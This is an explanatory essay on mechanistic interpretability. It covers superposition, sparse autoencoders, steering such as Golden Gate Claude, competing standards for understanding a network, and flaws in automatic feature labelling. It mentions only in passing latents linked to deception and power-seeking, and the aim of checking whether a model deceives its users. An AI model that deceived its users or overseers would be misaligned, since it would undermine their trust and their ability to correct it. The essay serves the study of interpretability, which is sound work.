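# The gap between finding interpretable features and understanding a language model's behaviour

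## How researchers find interpretable features in a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain neural networks by their internal computations. Researchers record the numbers a trained model computes as it runs and try to work out what they represent. Since 2023, the field's best-known results have been catalogues of units extracted from inside language models, first thousands and then millions of them. Researchers have given many of these units plain-language labels, such as "Arabic script" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". People disagree about how far such a catalogue explains what a model does and why.

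Supporters of AI safety rules often point out that AI models are "black boxes", meaning that nobody can follow how they arrive at their outputs. In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed new AI regulation, told President Biden in an open letter that recent advances had "resolved" this. The firm repeated the claim to the UK Parliament. Its partner Martin Casado also told the US Senate, in the *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), that advances by the AI industry "have now solved this problem", but he did not specify which advances.

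Interpretability researchers rejected this claim. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a web supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects some of their reactions. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the claim was false. He also called it "massively against the scientific consensus", according to *Lies and deception* (2024), an article that the journalist Garrison Lovely co-wrote. Casado later conceded that the claim was untrue. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter, said he "hadn't proofread" it.

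The people closest to the work have kept talking this way. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda still described models as "mysterious black boxes". Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind also contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed what the field had left to solve. So the claim was false. By late 2023, researchers had achieved something real but much smaller, and understanding it takes some background on how a language model works.

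### One pass through a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. One run of this computation is called a forward pass.

Given the prompt "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San", a language model first looks up a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, for each token. These vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between positions, so the vector at "San" can take in information from "Golden Gate Bridge". Then a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. Each neuron in the MLP multiplies every number in the incoming vector by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function. The simplest is the ReLU, which keeps positive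 numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Both blocks add their results to the vector they started from, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. "Francisco" should have one of the highest probabilities. The software around the model picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

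Training sets a language model's weights, which then stay the same for every prompt. The activations are the values that the network's units take on a given input, so they change with the prompt. The activations of one layer form a vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

Anyone who has a language model's weights can print out every activation for any prompt. The model is a black box only in the sense that people can't tell what those numbers mean by reading them.

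### Why neurons are hard to read

The natural place to start is with single neurons, some of which are easy to interpret. Image models, for example, contain neurons that respond to curves and others that respond to dog heads. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that such clean neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Most neurons in these models look polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Towards Monosemanticity* of a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. It's hard to know what to conclude when a neuron like this is active.

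The leading explanation for why single neurons are hard to interpret is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them share neurons. A feature here is a property of the input or the computation that the network itself represents, such as the text being in Korean. Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a mixture of neurons in fixed proportions, which need not line up with any single neuron. Word vectors provide some of the oldest evidence for this. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as if gender had its own direction.

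For example, three features, A, B and C, can share a layer of only two neurons whose values may be negative. Each feature has a direction 120 degrees from the other two: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). When several features are present, their vectors add up. Reading a feature back means multiplying the activation vector by that feature's direction, entry by entry, adding the products, and setting any negative result to zero.

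| Features present | Activation vector | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single active feature can be recovered perfectly, but two active at once are recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. The scheme therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. The first neuron takes the value 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so anyone who studied it alone would call it polysemantic, even though the layer stores all three features in separate directions. Real layers have thousands of dimensions rather than two, which leaves room for a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles, so each pair of features interferes only a little.

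Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can learn to store more features than it has dimensions without anyone designing it to. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover the list. With five features, two dimensions, and features that were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the researchers made the features sparse, the network stored extra ones, even though they interfered with each other. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. The researchers cautioned that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

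There is a complication that often goes missing in retellings. A neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for just one feature, the model predicts that case perfectly and has to guess among three tokens in every other case. Its average loss, the measure of prediction error that training pushes down, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The muddled neuron wins. The team had tried to build networks with clean neurons from the start, and reasoning like this, along with failed experiments, persuaded them to give up on it. (Neurons may not be hopeless, all the same: as If Anyone Builds It recounts, the research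 lab Transluce labelled individual activations in a small Llama model and used the labels to correct a mistake.)

### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions spread across many neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions from the activations alone. The tool that made the catalogues possible is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units at a time. Those units are its latents. Each latent is a candidate for a feature, and whether it really is one is a further question. (Anthropic's papers call the latents themselves "features", which blurs this.)

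Researchers first run a large body of text through the language model and save the activation vector x of one layer at each token. The SAE's encoder turns x into a much longer list of numbers, one for each latent:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights belonging to latent i, the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding up, and aᵢ is a constant. Because of the ReLU, a latent is either at zero or positive. The decoder then builds an approximation x′ of the original vector by adding up the latents' directions dᵢ, each in proportion to how active its latent is, plus a fixed vector b:

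x′ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts all the weights and constants to make the following loss small, on average, over the saved vectors:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents. The number λ sets how much accuracy training gives up for sparsity. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this form. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ huge.

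An example shows how the two terms conflict. Suppose an SAE has three latents, whose directions are A, B and C from the table above. The constants are zero, λ is 0.5, and the activation vector is (2, 0.2).

- If only the first latent is active, at strength 2, the rebuilt vector is (2, 0). The reconstruction error is 0.2² = 0.04, the penalty is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the loss is 1.04.
- If the first latent is active at 2.12 and the second at 0.23, the rebuilt vector is exact. The error is zero, but the penalty is 0.5 × 2.35, and the loss is about 1.17.

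The simpler account has the lower loss, so training favours it and leaves the remaining 0.2 as error. Reducing the first latent to 1.75 makes the account slightly less accurate but gives the lowest loss, 0.98. The penalty therefore pushes latents below their true values.

Training does not specify any concepts for the SAE to find, such as bridges or Arabic. Afterwards, a person, or now usually another language model, labels a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active and describing what they have in common. The loss also doesn't measure how the language model uses the activations. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage because it let them use a latent's effect on the output as an independent check on its label.

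The same team tried several stronger mathematical methods for splitting vectors into sparse parts, but preferred the SAE, partly because it can handle billions of data points. They also worried that a stronger method might find features that the language model itself cannot extract. An SAE has about the same computing power as an MLP layer, so the model can plausibly extract the features an SAE finds.

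### From 4,096 latents to 34 million

Bricken and colleagues published the first large demonstration in October 2023. They studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, far weaker than any chatbot of the time. They trained SAEs of many sizes on it, from 512 to 131,072 latents, and focused on a run with 4,096.

Their main example was a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When the researchers switched the latent off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron did the same job. The closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. The researchers also trained a second language model from a different random start, gave it its own SAE, and found a very similar latent, whose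 activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first. This is decent evidence that the latent reflects something the model learned rather than an accident of one training run.

"Towards Monosemanticity", which was the state of the art a month before the letter to President Biden, claimed less than its Arabic example might suggest. The researchers said they had picked their detailed examples because they were easy to check, and that a one-layer model might not be a good guide to deeper ones. They had found no satisfactory single measure of whether an SAE was working, so they relied partly on whether the latents made sense to them. They were agnostic about whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. They wrote that splitting a model into parts was "just the beginning" of the work.

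In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On a typical token fewer than 300 latents were active, and from these the SAEs recovered at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65% of the latents were dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left around 12 million. Templeton and colleagues described the set of features they found as an incomplete account of what the model represents.

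Many of the latents were far more abstract than anything in the one-layer model. One was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme code, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. The team had another Claude model write and test explanations for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons. The latents were clearly easier to explain on average.

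The most famous latent was for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, in several languages and in pictures, though the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. At weaker levels it also responded to other landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the name is misleading because most of the time the latent is active, the input is unrelated to the bridge.

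Once researchers have a direction like this, they can use it to detect a concept or to change what the model does. An older method of detection is the probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a chosen concept. To build one for the bridge, a researcher would collect activations from sentences that mention it and sentences that don't, then fit a direction that separates the two groups. The researcher chooses a probe's concept beforehand, whereas an SAE produces its latents first and researchers then work out what they represent. To change what the model does, researchers can add the direction to the activations or subtract it during the forward pass, which is called steering. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

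Anthropic put a steered version of the model online for 24 hours. *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model, when asked how to spend $10, recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and that it wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic stressed that it had only changed activations inside the model, without instructing it to play a part or training it further. The results are some evidence that the latent's label is right, because the researchers named the latent from texts on which it was active and then predicted its effect in conversations where it would normally have been inactive. But ordinary text does not bring the latent anywhere near ten times its maximum activation, so the demonstration is better evidence of what the direction can do to the model than of what it does in ordinary use.

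Anthropic presented the work to a general audience as the "first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model", which claims much less than a full explanation of the model. The paper was more cautious still. The researchers had found latents related to deception and power-seeking, but warned readers not to make too much of them, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. They had measured whether the Golden Gate Bridge was present when its latent was active, but had done only a basic check of whether the latent was reliably active when the bridge came up. They described the training loss as a proxy for their actual goal of finding interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour. They acknowledged in the abstract that "we lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations".

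## What counts as understanding a neural network

Whether a catalogue of latents explains a model depends on what an explanation has to achieve, and researchers haven't agreed on that. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the mechanistic interpretability community still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". The community has several informal standards, and an explanation can meet one while failing another.

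Under the most practical definition, from Sharkey and colleagues, people understand how a network makes decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs is very demanding, because they include inputs unlike any that anyone has tested. But the definition also covers someone whose partial knowledge of the mechanisms lets them control the network slightly better, which is a rather loose standard. It's clearer to consider the possible standards separately.

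### Four standards

Two tiny networks are enough to show how the standards differ. Both take two numbers, x and y, and output the larger one. The one-neuron network works like this:

h = ReLU(x − y), output = y + h

The two-neuron network works like this:

h = ReLU(x − y), k = ReLU(y − x), output = (x + y + h + k) / 2

For the inputs 5 and 3, h is 2 in both networks. The one-neuron network computes 3 + 2 and the two-neuron network computes (5 + 3 + 2 + 0) / 2, so both output 5.

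The most obvious standard is prediction. An explanation meets it if someone can use it to predict the network's output on inputs that weren't used to produce the explanation. Suppose two small networks both return the larger of two numbers but compute it in different ways. Someone who knows only that they return the larger number can predict both perfectly, without knowing what happens inside either one or being able to tell them apart. The same problem arises with full-size models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways, one through features that generalise and the other through a brittle shortcut. They propose scoring an explanation by how often people correctly predict a model's output with it, minus how often they do so without it. The subtraction matters because people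 can guess much of what a language model will write from knowing how people write.

A stricter standard requires an explanation to predict the effects of interventions, which are changes somebody makes inside the network. If we switch off h when the inputs are 5 and 3, the one-neuron network outputs 3 and the two-neuron network outputs 4. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses the notation of causal inference to distinguish observation from intervention. P(p | X = x) is the probability of p when X has the value x, while P(p | do(X = x)) is the probability of p when someone sets X to x. An explanation can get the first right and the second wrong. Barez and colleagues call research mechanistic only if it examines a model's internals and supports causal claims with interventions. They add that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker result than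 identifying the mechanism behind it. The intervention that made Claude describe itself as a bridge produced the weaker kind of result.

A different standard, compression, requires a description that is shorter than the network but still preserves its computation. "Subtract y from x, keep the result if it is positive, and add it to y" does this for the one-neuron network. "Return the larger number" is shorter, but it preserves only the outputs. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) measures an explanation's length by the number of bits needed to send it, and prefers the shortest explanation whose error stays below a chosen limit. Shortness is not enough for understanding, because a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) replies that even file compression depends on some sensitivity to structure,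 but accepts that compression alone does not establish what has been understood.

The last standard is rebuilding. Researchers use their account of how part of the network works to write a replacement, swap it in, and check whether the model performs as well as before. A vague account can't pass this test because researchers have to turn it into something that runs. However, if the two-neuron network were part of a larger model, replacing it with the one-neuron network wouldn't change performance, so the test would miss that our account of the mechanism was wrong. To catch the error, we would have to compare the values inside the replacement with those inside the original.

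### How much of the network a claim covers

Explanations also differ in scope. A researcher might explain why a model completed one prompt with "Francisco", how it completes place names in general, or what every part of it does. It's easy to mistake a narrow explanation for a broad one. When the one-neuron network is given the inputs 3 and 5, h is zero, so "the network outputs y and the neuron does nothing" correctly describes what the network does with those inputs, but not what it does in general.

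The tools work best at the narrowest scope. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for finding circuits identify the computation behind a single output token, and it remains hard to do the same for behaviour that unfolds over many tokens. Deception or a long chain of reasoning would be an example.

A claim to understand a network also needs to state how precise that understanding is. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) quote a maxim known as Dmitry's Koan, "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." Someone who wants to steer a model can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable to someone who has to guarantee its safety.

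### What full reverse engineering would mean

*Interpretability*, which Chris Olah wrote in 2021 for a call for research proposals by the funder Open Philanthropy, gives three ways to make the phrase "fully reverse engineer" precise. Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, had worked on the Circuits project, which tried to identify the algorithms encoded in the weights of image classifiers.

Olah's first proposal is to have a theory of every neuron, or of every feature if neurons are the wrong units, and to check the theories layer by layer. Checking a neuron means assuming the theories about the previous layer are correct and showing that the weights compute the claimed feature. As in a proof by induction, if every step holds, the whole chain from input to output holds. Olah thought the same procedure could verify some claims about a model's safety.

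Another standard is to have a theory that explains every parameter. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, the weights from a wheel detector to a car detector should be positive at the bottom of the image and nowhere else, because that is where cars have wheels. Ideally, such a theory would predict weights that nobody had looked at, or the effect of changing a weight. Olah admitted that changing a weight often has no simple effect that follows from the theory, even in a part of the network that one fully understands. So a theory could meet his standard and still predict the effects of interventions poorly.

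His remaining proposal is to reproduce the network with handwritten weights, without consulting the original. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports an attempt at this for InceptionV1's curve-detecting neurons. The handmade neurons responded to artificial curves of many radii and orientations roughly as the original neurons did.

Olah judged that researchers had roughly met all three standards for the curve circuits, which have about 50,000 parameters. By his count, they had reverse engineered about 30% of InceptionV1's neurons, more than for any other model, but he wrote that "no one fully understands any non-trivial neural network". He also pointed out that the layer-by-layer route relies heavily on the assumption that people can understand every feature.

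The alignment researcher Paul Christiano responded in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* that he thought replacing parts of a network without losing performance was "the right game to be playing", and that success would be stronger evidence than anything else then known about neural networks. But he wasn't satisfied with the curve experiment. Setting the curve neurons to zero had reduced the classifier's accuracy by 3.3%, and the handwritten version had recovered about half of that. Christiano noted that the sample was small enough for this to be noise. He added that zeroing neurons might do so much damage that even a crude substitute would recover half of it, and that curve detectors might be among the easiest parts of any network to replace.

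Christiano also disagreed with Olah about how to write the replacement. Olah had avoided looking at the original network while writing it, to reduce the risk of cheating. Christiano wanted researchers to go back and forth between the two, learning from every mismatch, and to use any efficient function as the replacement rather than copying the network's architecture. These changes make success more likely but harder to interpret, since someone who keeps adjusting a replacement until it works may end up with one they don't understand. Christiano accepted that researchers would have to make a subtler judgement about whether they understood what they had written.

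### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by the kind of explanation it produces, which must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers the neural network itself, not the software around it, such as the sampling method, prompts and tools. This restriction matters because people interact with whole systems, and only whole systems act in the world. Even a perfect model-level explanation might not be enough to predict what an agent with tools will do, let alone a group of agents.

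An explanation is ontic if it refers to things that exist in the network. "The model wants to please its user" could be a good rule of thumb for predicting answers without referring to anything inside the model, in which case it would not be ontic.

A causal-mechanistic explanation traces every step from cause to effect. It's not enough to report a correlation, cite a general law, or say what something is for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) takes a similar view from the philosophy of science, where a mechanism is a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces the phenomenon.

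An explanation is falsifiable if some possible observation would show that it is wrong. For example, we can easily test the claim that switching a latent off makes "Francisco" less likely after "San", but the claim that the latent has something to do with travel is hard to refute.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation whose intermediate values closely match the model's own activations at each layer. They call this explanatory faithfulness and contrast it with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only matching outputs. The one-neuron network is a behaviourally faithful explanation of the two-neuron network, but not an explanatorily faithful one. Explanatory faithfulness presupposes that there is a definite internal explanation to match, which Williams and colleagues doubt. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating any one level as the true one. Williams and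 colleagues would judge a way of dividing a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

### Someone who has every weight, and someone who has a table

Researchers can read every number in a network and still not understand how it works, as Lillicrap and Kording observed in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare such researchers to a physicist who knows every particle and force in the universe and can move any atom.

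The standards need to specify that predictions come from the explanation and that a replacement for part of the network comes from a theory, which is why Olah ruled out consulting the original. Otherwise, anyone who has all the weights would meet most of the standards. They could predict any output by running the network, predict the effect of any intervention by trying it on a copy, and rebuild any part by copying it. They would still clearly lack a shorter description of the network. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) argues on similar grounds that a network's full list of matrices is not an informative algorithm, while a much more compact description would be a strong form of explainability.

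A giant lookup table raises the same problem. *Representation in large language models* (2025) explains that a table listing every input beside its output can reproduce any finite function. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table for ten-token prompts would need about 10⁴⁷ rows. Anyone with the table could look up the model's output for any of those prompts, and with more rows could also look up the effects of interventions. Only a requirement of compression clearly rules out the table as understanding. This is a good reason to think that compactness is part of what we mean by understanding, and Lillicrap and Kording call it necessary, "at least so far".

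A capable network may have no compact description. Lillicrap and Kording point out that tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a similarly short set of rules for Go. Much of what people know about the world also consists of separate facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. A network with this knowledge has to store it somewhere. In 2019, researchers couldn't readily compress image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and the compressed versions were no easier to understand.

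But a long description can still be well organised. Olah imagined finding that language models consist mostly of a few large families of neurons, one of which stores facts according to a common scheme. Someone who knew the scheme could understand that family without knowing the facts, much as one can understand how a phone book works without memorising it. Image models provide some precedent. Many of their detectors are rotated or resized copies of each other, and noticing this can simplify the early circuits by a factor of up to 50. Whether language models contain similarly useful repetition is an empirical question.

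### The microprocessor study

It's hard to test methods of understanding on a system that nobody understands. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore chose a system that people understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip, which was used in early home computers and, in a slightly different version, in Atari's game console. Other researchers had photographed the chip and worked out its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors captured in the photographs. They had the simulated chip start up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour. They then analysed the chip with popular neuroscience methods, using far better data than anyone has about a brain.

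One of these methods was to damage the chip and see what broke. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped every game for 1,560, and stopped exactly one game for another 186. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and the games happen to depend on different operations, so Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some are Donkey Kong transistors.

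They also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to a particular stimulus. A few responded strongly, but none of the five they presented had any direct role in setting the brightness. A method that infers from the timing of activity which regions influence each other did somewhat better, finding some real connections on the chip but missing some obvious ones.

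The analysis closest to a sparse autoencoder split the activity of all the transistors into six components that add up in varying amounts. Jonas and Kording compared these components with 25 known signals inside the chip. Two matched phases of the clock that synchronizes the chip, and another matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. The method found real signals that the researchers could label correctly, but they still learned little about how the chip processes information.

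A student of computer engineering, by contrast, knows that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on the circuits that carry it out, stores the result and moves on to the next one. The circuit that does arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. The student can explain how each module's outputs depend on its inputs without mentioning most of the individual transistors.

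I̶t̶ would be a mistake to read the study as showing that complex systems are beyond understanding, since people do understand this one.

Jonas and Kording blamed the methods, and noted that damaging transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Interpretability researchers have more freedom because they can give a model any prompt. The study also tested neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers had designed, whereas a language model's mechanisms are produced by training. Still, the study shows that correct labels and real causal effects can fail to explain a mechanism.

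### Whether a human has to grasp the explanation

No single person needs to hold the whole explanation in mind. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* gives the example of an intelligence service, which may collectively understand something even though the relevant knowledge is scattered across files, algorithms and clerks. Christiano expected many neurons to be "complicated messes" that a person could grasp only one small aspect at a time. He still thought researchers could aim to write algorithms that perform as well as the network and that people fully understand, perhaps by building them from understandable parts. He also thought there was a good chance that researchers could automate the steps a human takes to understand a network, efficiently enough for the largest models.

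The harder case is a model that relies on concepts no human can grasp even in part. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description. They also score an explanation's causal validity separately from its human interpretability, so an explanation could score well on causal validity and still be unreadable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that effectively can't be translated into human terms. They conjecture that humans can understand everything important for an AI's behaviour, or, in a weaker version, most of it. They offer no argument for this, but they think the field can't succeed unless at least the weaker version is true. Lillicrap and Kording raised the possibility that only superhuman minds could understand such networks.

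Some researchers want explanations of networks that no person has to follow. One approach is to use mechanistic estimates, which calculate a network's average behaviour from its weights rather than from samples of its output. A calculation that a computer can check is enough to establish whether a model outputs a certain word less than once in a million prompts. But to establish whether the model is deceiving its users, someone also has to confirm that the quantity being calculated is deception. A correct proof about a concept nobody understands wouldn't show this, so people have to understand an explanation's conclusion even if they leave the steps to a computer.

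### What a list of labels lacks

Suppose someone labels the neuron h "active when x is larger than y". The label is correct for both tiny networks, and h has the same value in both on every input. But when x is 5 and y is 3, switching h off lowers the output by 2 in one network and by 1 in the other. The label doesn't include the weight from h to the output, or the fact that one of the networks has a second neuron.

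In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe what researchers must establish to get from an interpretable unit to a mechanism. Researchers need evidence that the network uses the information in the unit, since models can encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require. They also need to know which operation the unit performs. Switching the unit off doesn't settle this, because later parts of the model can partly compensate for its absence, and the measured effect then includes that compensation. Next, they need to work out which units depend on which others, and how. Finally, they need to find out what stays the same across different inputs, training runs and models.

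What a catalogue of latents must include to count as understanding depends on the standard. Predicting outputs on new text requires labels reliable enough to tell which latents will be active, and rules for getting from those latents to the output. Predicting the effects of interventions requires knowing how strongly each latent acts and how the rest of the model responds. Compression requires the labels and the connections between them to be shorter, taken together, than the computation they describe, and millions of separate labels don't describe a computation at all. Rebuilding the computation also requires a nearly complete catalogue, and the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left gaps even at the one point in the model they covered.

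## Is the label true of the unit?

Each label in a catalogue is a guess about what makes one latent active, and no person has checked most of them. A language model writes the labels, and a language model usually grades them too.

### How automatic labelling works

The method dates from May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. They published labels for all 307,200 neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, but conceded that people still wrote better ones. Researchers soon applied the same procedure to SAE latents.

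Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical way to label latents and test the labels. They run ten million tokens of text through a language model and its SAE, and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they choose 40 snippets of 32 tokens and mark which tokens the latent was active on and how strongly. Another language model uses these snippets to write a label, a short description of what they have in common. A language model then uses only this label to predict where the latent is active in other snippets. The better its predictions match the recorded activations, the higher the label's score.

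Bills and colleagues scored labels by simulation, in which a model predicts the unit's activity on every token and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. This is expensive, so Paulo and colleagues prefer yes-or-no tests. In detection, the scorer predicts which snippets activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in the snippets are already marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are in the right places. A label that names the right word but ignores its context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection. When people rated 81 of the labels, their ratings correlated most strongly with the fuzzing scores, at 0.69. Writing the labels costs about $200 per million latents, which makes catalogues of this size possible.

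A label and its score depend heavily on which snippets the labeller and the scorer see. In a made-up example, a latent is active on 1,000 tokens in a large body of text, and a language model labels it "coffee" after reading the snippets with the 20 strongest activations.

| Strength of activation | Active tokens | Of these, about coffee | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Middle | 300 | 90 | 30% |
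| Weakest | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 245 | 24.5% |

The label looks almost perfect when the test snippets come from the strongest 100 cases, but it is wrong about three times out of four over the whole range.

Superposition gives some reason to expect noise, so one could defend the label by treating the weak activations as noise. The label would then apply only to activations above a certain threshold, and anyone who wants to use the latent as a coffee detector would need to know that threshold.

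### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

EleutherAI, the non-profit research group where most of Paulo's team worked, gives the example of a latent that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it covers every activation but also predicts many that don't occur. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses all the cases with "won't", although every activation it predicts does occur.

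Precision and recall measure these errors separately. Precision is the share of a label's predicted activations that occur, so a label that is too broad has low precision. Recall is the share of actual activations that the label covers, so a label that is too narrow has low recall. A label can be both too broad and too narrow. If the text in the invented example contained 490 tokens about coffee, the latent would be active on only half of them, so the label would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 24.5%.

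Choosing different snippets doesn't fully solve this. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the strongest activations were specific but missed many weaker ones. Labels written from the whole range covered more, but some were too broad to be very informative.

The usual tests are especially bad at catching labels that are too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) explains why, using the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001", so half of the label is wrong. Bills and colleagues' score used ten snippets, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. The strongest snippets all contain "2000", so the test can reveal the error only if a random snippet contains "2001". If one snippet in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the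 five does is about 0.5%, and the label will almost always get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues then looked for such errors deliberately. They took 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of all neurons. For each label, they had a language model list words and phrases that fitted it, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also collected texts on which the neuron was active and checked whether these fitted the label. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Among these 300 neurons, labels with higher original scores weren't more accurate (correlation −0.1).

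These were neurons, and we shouldn't expect a short label to fit a polysemantic neuron well. Latents score clearly higher than neurons in Paulo and colleagues' tests. But the problem with random snippets is worse for latents, because ordinary text contains very few near misses for a latent with a very specific meaning.

A label may also have low precision because the latent itself is unreliable. A latent for harmful requests may not be active on some of them, and reading only the texts on which it was active can't reveal this. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for this without using a label. They show a language model 15 snippets on which a latent was active, ask for ten similar new texts, and count how many activate the latent. They tested an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents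 whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

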